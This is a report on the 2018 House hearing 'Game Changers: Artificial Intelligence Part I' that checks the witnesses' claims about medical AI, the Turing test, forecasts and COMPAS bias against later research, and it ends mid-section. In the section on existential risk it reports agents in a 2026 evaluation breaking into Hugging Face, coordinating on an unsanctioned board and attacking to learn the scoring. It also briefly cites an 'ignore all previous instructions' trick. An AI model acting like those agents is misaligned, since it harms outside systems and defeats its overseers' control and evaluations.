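# The February 2018 House Hearing "Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part I"

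## What was the hearing, and why was it held?

The Information Technology Subcommittee of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held the hearing "Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part I" on February 14, 2018. Four experts told members of Congress what artificial intelligence (AI) could do and what they thought the federal government should do about it. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). They held two more hearings on AI that spring and published their conclusions in September in a 15-page white paper, *Rise of the Machines* (2018).

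### What the subcommittee could do

Congressional committees write laws and oversee the agencies that carry them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* defines oversight as the "review, monitoring, and supervision" of federal agencies, programs and policies. Hurd's subcommittee had only oversight duties. The House Oversight Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2017) gave it "oversight jurisdiction" over the government's computer systems and their security, emerging technologies, intellectual property, telecommunications and privacy. The Government Operations subcommittee had both oversight and legislative jurisdiction.

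Hurd could call witnesses, question them under oath and embarrass an agency in public. For most other things he needed the full committee. Its chairman, Trey Gowdy, had to approve every hearing date and held the subpoena power. The full committee had to approve any formal oversight report by majority vote before it was printed. Gowdy could refer a bill to the subcommittee for members to amend, but they would then have to send it back to the full committee, because subcommittees normally cannot report directly to the House, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*. To become law, the bill would still have had to pass the House and Senate and go to the president.

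That left publicity, which the subcommittee had already used with some success. In December 2014 Congress had passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a law to modernize the government's computer systems and strengthen its IT workforce. The committee then worked with the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, on a scorecard that graded each agency from A to F on carrying out the law, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) Scorecard 5.0* (2017). New grades came out roughly every six months. Three months before the AI hearing, Hurd announced a D+ for the Department of Energy, an A- for the US Agency for International Development and a C- for the Small Business Administration, at a hearing where officials from all three were there to testify (*Opening Statement*,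 2017). Seventeen agencies got an F in a new category, managing software licenses.

Hurd meant to treat AI the same way. During the February hearing, he warned any federal agency chief information officers who were watching to expect a new question: "what are you doing to introduce artificial intelligence into your operations?" He thought it would come with the sixth scorecard. His remarks are in the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018).

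Hurd's background probably mattered too. He was a former CIA officer with a computer science degree who had worked in cybersecurity. Jason Chaffetz, the incoming committee chairman, picked him to run the new subcommittee before Hurd had taken his seat in Congress, Nextgov reported in *Chaffetz announces new IT subcommittee* (2014). Hurd was modest about his expertise, telling the witnesses that if AI ran on Fortran 77, a programming language from the 1970s, "I'd be your guy". After Democrats won the House in November 2018, Gerry Connolly announced that his Government Operations subcommittee would absorb Hurd's, FedScoop reported.

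### Washington and AI in early 2018

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in its last months. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out on October 12, 2016 with 23 policy recommendations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). A research strategy appeared the same month, and a report on automation and the economy followed in December. In February 2018, two members of the subcommittee used the first report: Kelly quoted it on the lack of women and minorities in the AI workforce, and Connolly cited it on cybersecurity. The Trump administration mentioned AI in its 2017 National Security Strategy but did not hold a summit on AI until May 2018.

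China had moved faster, publishing a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, a date that Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, called "right around the corner". A week before the hearing, the board and director of the National Science Foundation said they expected China to pass the United States in total research and development spending by the end of the year. The witnesses had no good figure for AI alone. When Kelly asked what China was investing in AI, Etzioni could say only that the sum was "certainly in the billions".

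Congress itself had done little on AI. Hurd and Kelly counted six congressional hearings on the subject by September 2018. Three were their own, and the House science committee held a fourth in June 2018. The other two, both in the Senate, came before theirs, so by their count the February session was the first House hearing on AI. Senator Ted Cruz chaired the first Senate hearing on November 30, 2016, with witnesses from OpenAI, NASA, Microsoft, a cancer center and Carnegie Mellon University. His office called it the first hearing in Congress solely about AI in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Roger Wicker led the second, on machine learning and algorithms, on December 12, 2017 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

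### What Hurd and Kelly wanted from it

In *Opening Statement*, Hurd (2018) said he wanted the series to end with "a clear idea of what it takes" for the United States to stay ahead in AI, because dominance in the field was "a guaranteed leg up" in geopolitics and economics. He also wanted agencies to use AI to defend infrastructure, make better decisions and do more with less money. In a committee video that Route Fifty quoted in *House dives into artificial intelligence*, he spoke of deciding where to spend federal money by analyzing large volumes of data.

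The House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* page (2018) gave two purposes for the hearing: to increase understanding of AI, and to discuss its development, its uses, the barriers to its adoption, and the challenges and advantages of using it in government. In the background notes, which do not mention bias, the committee added that few people in the public or private sector understood AI clearly, that government adoption could improve security and save time and money, and that other countries' investments made American competitiveness a matter of national security.

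Kelly spent most of her opening statement on the shortage of women, African Americans and Hispanics in the technology industry and on algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, who qualifies for public benefits and who is released before trial. Her main example was an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into risk scores that some judges used. Hurd's opening statement described the hearing rather differently, though the transcript shows no friction between the two, and Hurd called Kelly his friend.

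The subcommittee planned to hear from experts in February, agencies in March and people concerned with public policy in April, and it followed that plan. The House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* page for Part II (2018), held on March 7, lists officials from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security. Part III, on April 18, explicitly addressed bias, ethics, privacy and transparency. The committee's *Game Changers* page for Part III (2018) lists speakers from the Consumer Technology Association, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and Harvard's Belfer Center.

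### Who testified, and who did not

Amir Khosrowshahi was vice president and chief technology officer of Intel's Artificial Intelligence Products Group. Charles Isbell was a professor and executive associate dean at Georgia Tech's College of Computing. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up in 2014, and he was also a professor at the University of Washington. Ian Buck was a vice president at NVIDIA and general manager of what the witness list calls its "Tesla Data Center Business". (Tesla was NVIDIA's name for a line of data-center processors and had nothing to do with the carmaker.)

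Two of the four witnesses worked for companies that sold chips for AI. NVIDIA dominated that market and Intel wanted to, according to *Intel, NVIDIA Call for Government Support of AI* (Feldman, 2018). Both companies stood to gain from almost anything that led the government to fund or buy more AI, and Buck recommended that every major agency invest in it. Their financial interest is relevant when the witnesses seem to agree, but it does not make the advice wrong. Isbell, who did not work for a chip company, also asked for more research money.

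No civil-liberties group, labor union or consumer organization testified. Kelly had talked about defendants, borrowers and people applying for benefits, and Khosrowshahi raised the workers whom AI would displace, but no witness was there to represent them. The later hearings did little to fill this gap. They heard from the Consumer Technology Association, which is an industry trade group despite its name, and whose president, Gary Shapiro, had already praised the series in the committee's announcement of it. The closest to an exception was the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and which Hurd and Kelly class as a civil-society group. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, wrote to Hurd and Kelly on April 19, the day after the last hearing, and they quoted the letter in their white paper.

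### The session

Hurd opened the hearing at 2:23 p.m., 23 minutes late, in Room 2154 of the Rayburn House Office Building. Six of the subcommittee's twelve members attended. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican from the full committee, joined as a guest after Hurd asked for unanimous consent. The witnesses took an oath and had five minutes each. Khosrowshahi spoke first, followed by Isbell, Etzioni and Buck.

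Massie asked the first questions. He had worked on hardware at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI lab in the 1990s, at the same time as Isbell, and he asked what had changed since then and how long it would be before a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Kelly then asked about research budgets, diversity, schools and bias. Hurd asked which research the government should pay for and what could go wrong with AI besides bias. Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked about cyberattacks, with the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax in mind, and Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about privacy. In a second turn, Hurd asked how an agency should begin with AI, and gave the four witnesses a total of one minute to name the government data they wanted and the skills college students needed. Justin Amash and Raja Krishnamoorthi were present but asked no questions.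 Hurd adjourned the hearing at 3:54 p.m.

The hearing was more like a seminar than an interrogation, with members mostly asking for explanations. No agency was there to defend itself. Hurd was relaxed about time limits, and Kelly said her time was almost up, saw that it wasn't, and continued. The few sharp disagreements were between witnesses.

### Machine learning, narrow AI and general AI

Most of what the witnesses called AI was machine learning, which means building a statistical model from example data and using it to make predictions about new cases. Etzioni explained it in his written statement with pictures of animals. People first choose the categories, in his example cats, dogs and flying animals. They collect examples and turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. They label each vector with its category. The algorithm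 then uses the labeled vectors to produce a model, essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers, set so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model can then predict the category of a new, unlabeled picture.

Etzioni called the algorithm's share of this work "the last mile of learning" because people had done the rest by hand. The same method separates spam from other email, turns speech into text and keeps a car on the road.

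Khosrowshahi gave a shorter version near the end of the session, when Hurd asked how to bring AI into an agency. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he described data, a model, and inferences. The data has statistical properties that differ from place to place, so video from a car in the United States will have different properties from video from a car in Canada. The model captures those properties as closely as possible. An inference is the model's answer to a question, such as whether a stop sign is coming up. How far to rely on that answer depends on how good the model is, and a model can work well on the data used to build it but poorly on data with different properties.

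The leading kind of model in 2018 was the neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. Training sets the strength of the connections and takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which made chip makers important to AI. NVIDIA had designed its graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, but they also suited training because they do huge numbers of calculations at once. Buck told the subcommittee that teaching a computer to recognize vehicles took about 100 million data points and images, and that GPUs had cut the time from months to about a day.

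A model that recognizes vehicles can do nothing else, so people in the field call it narrow AI. Hurd and Kelly define narrow AI as AI that solves specific tasks, such as translating languages or playing a game. They define general AI as AI that can accomplish more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. Etzioni called narrow systems "AI savants". His main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. He wrote that AlphaGo could not play poker or cross a street, and that it did not know it had won.

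### Two records of one hearing

The Government Publishing Office issued the transcript as Serial No. 115-65. It records what people said in the room. The four witnesses also filed written statements, but the printed volume reproduces these only as images, so the online text version has a missing-graphics notice in place of each one. The committee's page for the hearing links to all four statements. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, also hosts Etzioni's, with a rough machine-read text.

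The witnesses' written statements do not always match what they said at the hearing. Etzioni's is plainly the script of an earlier talk, since it opens with "Good morning", though the hearing was in the afternoon, and refers to slides and a show of hands from "a techy crowd". At the hearing he dropped most of it and used much of his time to respond to what Isbell had just said about transparency. The difference matters more for Khosrowshahi, who asked lawmakers for "a light touch" in his spoken opening. In his written statement, which Feldman quotes, he also told the government to consider which uses of AI "require algorithm explainability", to limit discrimination and harm. The transcript alone therefore makes Intel seem more hostile to rules than it was.

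## What did the witnesses say AI could do, and were they right?

Massie asked what threshold AI had crossed since his time at MIT, where he had chosen hardware "because the software problem was too hard", as it still seemed to him. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Khosrowshahi cited more computing power, more data and better algorithms. He seemed least sure about the algorithms, telling Massie that they "potentially have not changed so much" before crediting the field with a remarkable amount of innovation.

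In his written statement, Isbell (2018) explained that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, updates an algorithm that dates from about the time he was born. Twenty years before the hearing, he wrote, computers could handle only one or two layers. Experts had to tune by hand both the network's structure and its features, the properties of an image or a sound that it took into account. Cheap computing and plentiful data allowed networks to learn much of this themselves.

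In his written statement, Buck (2018) dated "the Big Bang of modern AI" to 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to recognize objects in pictures, using one million images and two NVIDIA processors. Training took about a week, and Buck estimated that it would have taken nearly a year without the processors. Krizhevsky then won a competition against researchers who had spent their careers coding such systems by hand.

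Buck had an obvious interest in a history that centers on NVIDIA's chips, and he left it out of his spoken statement. But researchers elsewhere also date the change to 2012. *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) says that deep learning had led the major computer vision competitions since that year. The researchers also tested Krizhevsky's design on their own images, and it was the least accurate of four, at 92.1 percent against 98.4 percent for the best. So the algorithms had improved since 2012 too.

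### Two heart diseases

Khosrowshahi's first example of what AI could already do came from cardiology. He said that heart disease kills one in four people in the United States, and that experienced doctors make the right diagnosis three times out of four and less experienced ones half the time. Researchers using AI, he said, had recently distinguished two types of heart disease "9 out of 10 times". He did not name the two types, and a listener could easily have concluded that AI was better than doctors at diagnosing heart disease in general.

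In the written statement, Khosrowshahi (2018) named the heart conditions as pericarditis and cardiomyopathy and cited an Intel web page. His figures match Intel's 2017 account of work by the cardiologist Partho Sengupta and Saffron, an AI company Intel bought in 2015. Constrictive pericarditis affects the sac around the heart, and cardiomyopathy affects the heart muscle. Doctors rarely have to tell the two apart, but doing so is hard because the symptoms are similar, and mistaking the first for the second can kill the patient.

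Khosrowshahi of Intel described a trial with 15 patients who had constrictive pericarditis and 15 who had restrictive cardiomyopathy. The published study he probably meant was larger, with 50 patients who had the first disease and 44 who had the second. Software tracked the movement of the heart muscle in ultrasound images. The classifier counted which pairs of measurements tended to occur together in each disease, then compared a new patient with both sets of counts. This is not deep learning, although Khosrowshahi's written statement introduced it as an example.

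The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Differential Diagnosis of Cardiomyopathy Phenotypes* reports that Sengupta's method was 93.7 percent accurate, so "9 out of 10" was a fair summary. The comparison with doctors is much weaker, because the researchers never gave the 94 cases to cardiologists. Intel's account gives no source for the doctors' success rates.

The new method also added little to what cardiologists already measured. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure for diagnostic tests, is here the chance that the test ranks a random patient with one disease above a random patient with the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four standard measurements alone had an AUC of 0.942. Adding the muscle-tracking data and the classifier raised it to 0.962.

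All the patients came from existing databases, and the team did not test the classifier on patients from anywhere else. Another team later tested a deep-learning model on outside patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Deep Learning For Differentiation of Constrictive Pericarditis and Restrictive Cardiomyopathy Using Echocardiography* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.84 on those patients, in a study of 381 people, and suggests further testing of the model's usefulness. Khosrowshahi was describing a hope as if it were already happening when he told Congress in 2018 that AI "democratizes expert diagnoses for patients and doctors everywhere in the world".

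### An 85 percent cut in errors

In her opening statement, Kelly cited an MIT study in which machine learning "reduced human errors by 85 percent" in analyzing the cells of lung cancer patients. She probably meant the paper by Wang and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and MIT, which reported the same percentage. If so, she named the wrong cancer, because their slides showed lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and the task was to find out whether the cancer had spread.

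The team entered a contest with 270 slides for training and 130 for testing. It cut the training slides into millions of small patches, each labeled as tumor or normal, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. For a new slide, the network produced a map of how likely each spot was to contain tumor, and a second program turned the map into a single probability for the slide. The system won the contest with an AUC of 0.925. A pathologist who examined the same slides did better, with 0.966. Combining the two sets of judgments raised the AUC to 0.995.

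The 85 percent figure is the drop in error rate from 3.4 percent for the pathologist alone to 0.52 percent for the pathologist and algorithm combined. Error rate here means the distance from a perfect AUC, not the share of patients a doctor would misdiagnose. The algorithm alone had an error rate of 7.5 percent, more than twice the pathologist's. Combining the two helped because they tended to make different mistakes, but the result is based on only one pathologist.

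*Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* describes a trial closer to hospital practice. Six pathologists reviewed 70 slides with and without an algorithm that outlined suspicious areas. With the algorithm, they found 91 percent of the smallest tumors they were looking for, up from 83 percent. They therefore missed roughly half as many, which is a real benefit but well below an 85 percent reduction. They also reviewed those images in about half the time.

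### Figures from business

Buck cited no study for his cybersecurity figures. When Connolly asked about attacks on federal networks, Buck relayed what a startup that NVIDIA worked with was "claiming". According to the startup, the best existing software caught about 62 percent of potential threats, while its own AI could detect malware with over 90 percent accuracy and cut false alarms from 2 percent to under 0.1 percent. (The transcript has "the top AI software" for the weaker product, but Buck may well have said "AV", for antivirus.) Buck did not name the startup or describe its test.

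On a network that handles a million harmless files a day, a false alarm rate of 2 percent would produce 20,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000. Connolly asked, "So why aren't we doing it?" Buck answered that the AI "just needs to be developed", which suggests that the figures were for an unfinished product.

Buck's written and spoken testimony also differed on how much Google had saved with AI. He wrote that Google had used AI to cut the cost of cooling its data centers by about 40 percent. According to the transcript, he said at the hearing that Google had cut the cost of the data centers themselves by 40 percent, which would be a far larger saving.

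### The Turing test

Massie finished with what he called a "speed round". He asked how many years it would take AI to pass the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test's original form, a person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is the human.

Khosrowshahi said "Twenty-plus". Isbell said it would be the day after he died, "because that's how these things usually work". Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pressed him, said "decades". Only Etzioni separated the test from the larger question of human-level intelligence. He called the test "kind of a test of human gullibility" and expected AI to pass it "much sooner than is said".

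He was right. Seven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each of the 1,023 games analyzed, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. When told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 percent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, managed only 23 percent, so the interrogators were not choosing at random.

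Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent, and the undergraduates could reliably tell both from people. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, addressed both points in a test in Finnish. They had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions, and they set no time limit, so games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail, partly because its training data would have contained much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. This also suggests that people could not reliably tell the model from a person, although the test had no ELIZA for comparison and too few games to rule out some ability to tell.

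Both experiments also support Etzioni's remark about gullibility. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of Jones and Bergen's games, and they often cited writing style as the reason for their choice. Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence than Massie assumed in his question. But "Twenty-plus" and "decades" were badly wrong as forecasts of when a machine would pass.

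### What AI could not do

The witnesses were more reliable when they described the AI of their own day. Massie had also asked what next big milestone would deserve a large prize. Isbell named a machine as sophisticated as a child of three to five, which had been the aim of Cog, a 1990s MIT robot project. Etzioni wanted a system that could handle many tasks. He said that every new system meant "starting from scratch", with people setting up the architecture by hand and training it on millions of examples, and that the field was "very far" from anything better.

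Within a few years, the same general-purpose models could write software, translate and answer questions about medicine, with no new training for each task. Jones and Bergen only had to write instructions to make GPT-4.5 play a shy young internet user. Etzioni described the systems of 2018 accurately but seems to have overestimated how long their main limitation would last.

Etzioni also said that AI lacked common sense, which was why machines struggled with language. He told Hurd that "all you have to do is turn to Alexa or Siri" to realize how little they understood. As an example of the harm this could do, he imagines in his written statement asking an assistant to free up space on his hard drive. It does so by deleting a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and every copy of it.

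Nobody at the hearing suggested how to measure common sense, so it is hard to say how much machines now have. Their weakness in conversation has largely gone. Etzioni said companies like Google, Intel and Facebook would not do basic research in areas such as common sense and language, but OpenAI and Facebook's parent company, Meta, built the models that passed the Turing test.

Isbell's two concerns have aged better. He thought researchers were neglecting "long-lived AI", systems that learn and live with people for 10, 20 or 30 years, as people do with one another. Neither a five-minute chat nor a single piece of work can test that. He also said that developers tended to build systems without thinking about adversaries. He gave the example of a spam filter, which will fall behind if its makers "freeze" it and then release it, because spammers work out its rules and change their messages.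 Khosrowshahi was more optimistic, saying that top researchers were already working on such problems.

This problem was still unsolved in 2025. The interrogators who did best against the models Jones and Bergen tested said something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore all its previous instructions.

### Human-level AI and the future of neural networks

Etzioni predicted "true human-level intelligence" in "20, 25 years and beyond", which means 2038 to 2043 at the earliest. Khosrowshahi's written statement included an Intel policy paper that also described general AI as "a long way" off. These forecasts cover years still to come, and the evidence so far is mixed.

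The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, real freelance projects that people once did for pay, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for one of Anthropic's models. The best agents still fail at most of the projects, but if they keep improving at that rate, they seem likely to match the professionals well before 2038.

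Forecasters are more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Both dates are later than Etzioni's, but the milestone is more demanding than an ordinary reading of "human-level". The institute also polled people in April and May, months before Anthropic's result. Etzioni could still be right, though he went too far in calling human-level AI "effectively beyond the foreseeable future".

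Khosrowshahi made the boldest forecast of the day near the end, when Hurd asked how an agency should introduce AI. He said that the field had changed over 80 years and would change again. Neural networks were leading it at the time, but in five years, "I guarantee it's going to be something different." Neural networks were still dominant in February 2023, and the large language models of 2026 are neural networks too. He could fairly reply that these models differ greatly from the image classifiers of 2018, but on any ordinary reading the guarantee failed. He then described AI more simply as data, a model and inferences, and that description still works.

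### Intelligence, autonomy and existential risk

Etzioni used much of his written statement to argue against the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. His main point was that intelligence and autonomy are different, which he illustrated with a two-by-two table. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night were his example of high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo was his example of the reverse, because the only decision it makes is its next move. A computer virus is dangerous because it copies itself from machine to machine, which takes no intelligence. Similarly, he thought the nightmare was a weapon that could decide to kill without a human involved, whereas intelligence might help a weapon spare civilians.

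Etzioni therefore thought AI would remain a tool. He said cars would become safer drivers, but a hundred of them were not going to "band together" and take over the White House. He quoted Elon Musk's warning that with AI "we're summoning the demon" and answered it partly with jokes, including the roboticist Rod Brooks's advice that anyone worried about the Terminator should close the door. His statement also has the Mars comparison that Buck used at the hearing, which Etzioni credits to the computer scientist Andrew Ng. His more serious argument, taken from his colleague Eric Horvitz, was that the absence of AI was already killing people, because software could catch some of the mistakes that exhausted doctors make.

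The witnesses said little about whether AI could become a threat to humanity. Etzioni told the subcommittee that AI was "not something that's going to take over", and Isbell said it was not the malevolent AI of science fiction. No witness argued otherwise, and no member asked about it.

Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is a good one, and he was right that the danger often lies in autonomy. But it is reassuring only while intelligent systems have little autonomy, and AI companies have since worked hard to give them more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board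 and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to seize power.

Etzioni dismissed the existential risk from AI because AI systems were narrow and decided almost nothing for themselves. Neither is true of the leading systems now, and the lack of a catastrophe in the eight years since the hearing doesn't settle whether he was right.

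## Where did they disagree about bias, transparency and regulation?

Kelly cited a ProPublica investigation of a computer program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, she said the program was "not only inaccurate, but biased against African Americans", and that a lack of transparency made such problems worse.

The program was COMPAS, sold by Northpointe. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 47.7 percent of those who reoffended as lower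 risk, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants who reoffended.

Kelly overstated the finding slightly, quoting it as "twice as likely" where the reporters had written "almost twice as likely". She also spoke of sentencing, but Broward County used the scores only for decisions about release before trial. Judges in Wisconsin did see the scores at sentencing. One of them, James Babler, rejected a plea deal of a year in county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower, and gave him two years in state prison instead. Babler later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have chosen that in the first place without COMPAS.

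### Where bias comes from

When Kelly asked what biases the witnesses had seen, Buck said there was "nothing biased about AI in itself as a technique". He said bias came from the data, and a good data scientist would look for it. He recommended traceability, in which developers record each change they make to a neural network and its data. If the finished system makes a bad judgment, they can find where the bias came in.

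Isbell agreed about data but disagreed that the technique was neutral. People want to believe that technology is no more biased than a hammer, he said, but even a hammer is biased, because it only works in certain ways. He recalled that when he was at MIT's AI lab, a friend complained that he was "breaking" the lab's face-recognition software, because the researchers had trained it on pictures of people with much lighter skin. They found ways around "the problem of me", as he put it, and published their papers. Better algorithms came later. He thought developers could go for decades without noticing the bias in the questions they asked and the problems they chose.

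The story shows a limit of Buck's remedy. A log would have recorded exactly which photographs the MIT researchers used, but they would have had no reason to see anything wrong with the photographs until Isbell came along.

Etzioni's written statement also counts against Buck. He explained that machine learning can amplify a bias in its data because it looks for general patterns. If lenders had turned down applicants of one race some of the time, a model might turn them down more often. He said the problem had a technical answer and mentioned a colleague's prize-winning paper, probably *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. In the paper's training pictures, cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men, and the trained model raised the gap to 68 percent. The paper's correction was only a partial answer, since it removed a little under half of the amplification.

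### Can a risk score be fair?

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defended COMPAS on the grounds of "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk rating is right equally often for black and white defendants. ProPublica agreed that COMPAS met this standard. About 60 percent of the people rated higher risk reoffended, whatever their race. Northpointe called the unequal errors a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores.

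Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that a score with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates when one group reoffends more often than the other, unless the score never raises a false alarm. An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

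| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60 percent) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False alarm rate | 40 percent | 27 percent |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people and makes more false alarms. Those false alarms also fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders the score flags, then

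false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *c*.

When *PPV* and *c* are fixed, the rate has to rise as *p* rises. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

The court could equalize the false alarm rates by lowering Group A's to 27 percent. To do this while keeping the flags 60 percent reliable, it would have to flag only 333 people, and would catch 200 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. It could instead keep catching 300, but then the flags would not be equally reliable, since 69 percent of flagged people in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Group B.

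Chouldechova's result was a year old at the time of the hearing, but nobody mentioned it. It weakens the remedies Kelly proposed, since neither open code nor a more diverse workforce can change the arithmetic. The harm to defendants remains, because if a high score brings a harsher penalty, people in Group A who would never have reoffended will receive that penalty more often. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant.

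The arithmetic may not explain everything either. After adjusting for criminal history, age, gender and whether people went on to reoffend, the reporters found that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. But the adjustment left out education and employment, which Northpointe's formula also used, so the finding doesn't settle whether the score treated equally risky people differently.

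Isbell made a more basic objection in 2022 testimony to the House Science Committee. He wrote that the scores are supposed to predict crime but really predict another arrest and conviction. People from heavily policed neighborhoods are more likely to be arrested again, which raises their scores and can bring still more policing. If he is right, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent may reflect heavier policing in some neighborhoods. This illustrates his 2018 point that bias can come from the question being asked.

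### Compared with whom?

Etzioni thought the discussion held machines to too high a standard. People were making these decisions already, he said, and people are often racist and sexist. Anyone who insisted on "bias-free technology" would fail, and the aim should be to do better than today. Khosrowshahi agreed that human decisions are hard to see into. (The transcript has him saying that "humans are transparent", but he had just said the opposite and presumably did so again.)

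Etzioni cited studies showing that judges rule badly when they are hungry. In his written statement, he imagined an AI system telling a judge that it may be time for a snack. He was almost certainly referring to research by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011) describes their study of more than 1,000 parole decisions by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65 percent of the time right after a food break, and the rate then fell to nearly zero before the next break.

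The researchers recorded when judges took breaks, not how hungry they were, and the size of the effect made some experts suspicious. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell, said the judges might have ordered the cases without the researchers noticing. Levav replied that the order was arbitrary. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break and won 15 percent of the time, against 35 percent for prisoners with one. Danziger's team answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. Economists who later studied parole found a similar but weaker pattern. Breaks probably matter somewhat, but a fall from 65 percent to nearly zero is not a reliable measure of how bad human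 judges are.

A month before the hearing, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) had published a more useful comparison, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data and asked who would reoffend. The recruits' pooled answers were right 67 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the recruits wrongly predicted that 37 percent of black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants would. The figures for COMPAS were 40 and 25 percent. Northpointe objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study misdescribed the COMPAS model and did not test its findings on separate data. Etzioni had asked for systems that are better than people. The recruits were not judges, but on this evidence COMPAS was not clearly better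 than they were.

### Transparency and accuracy

Isbell wanted the country to require AI systems to be more transparent. He thought people should be able to find out what kind of data a system learned from, since it helps to know that a medical AI learned to detect heart attacks mostly from men's data. He also thought people should be able to inspect the system, and that it should be able to explain its decisions. A loan applicant who learns why a lender considers him a higher risk can check or dispute the reason.

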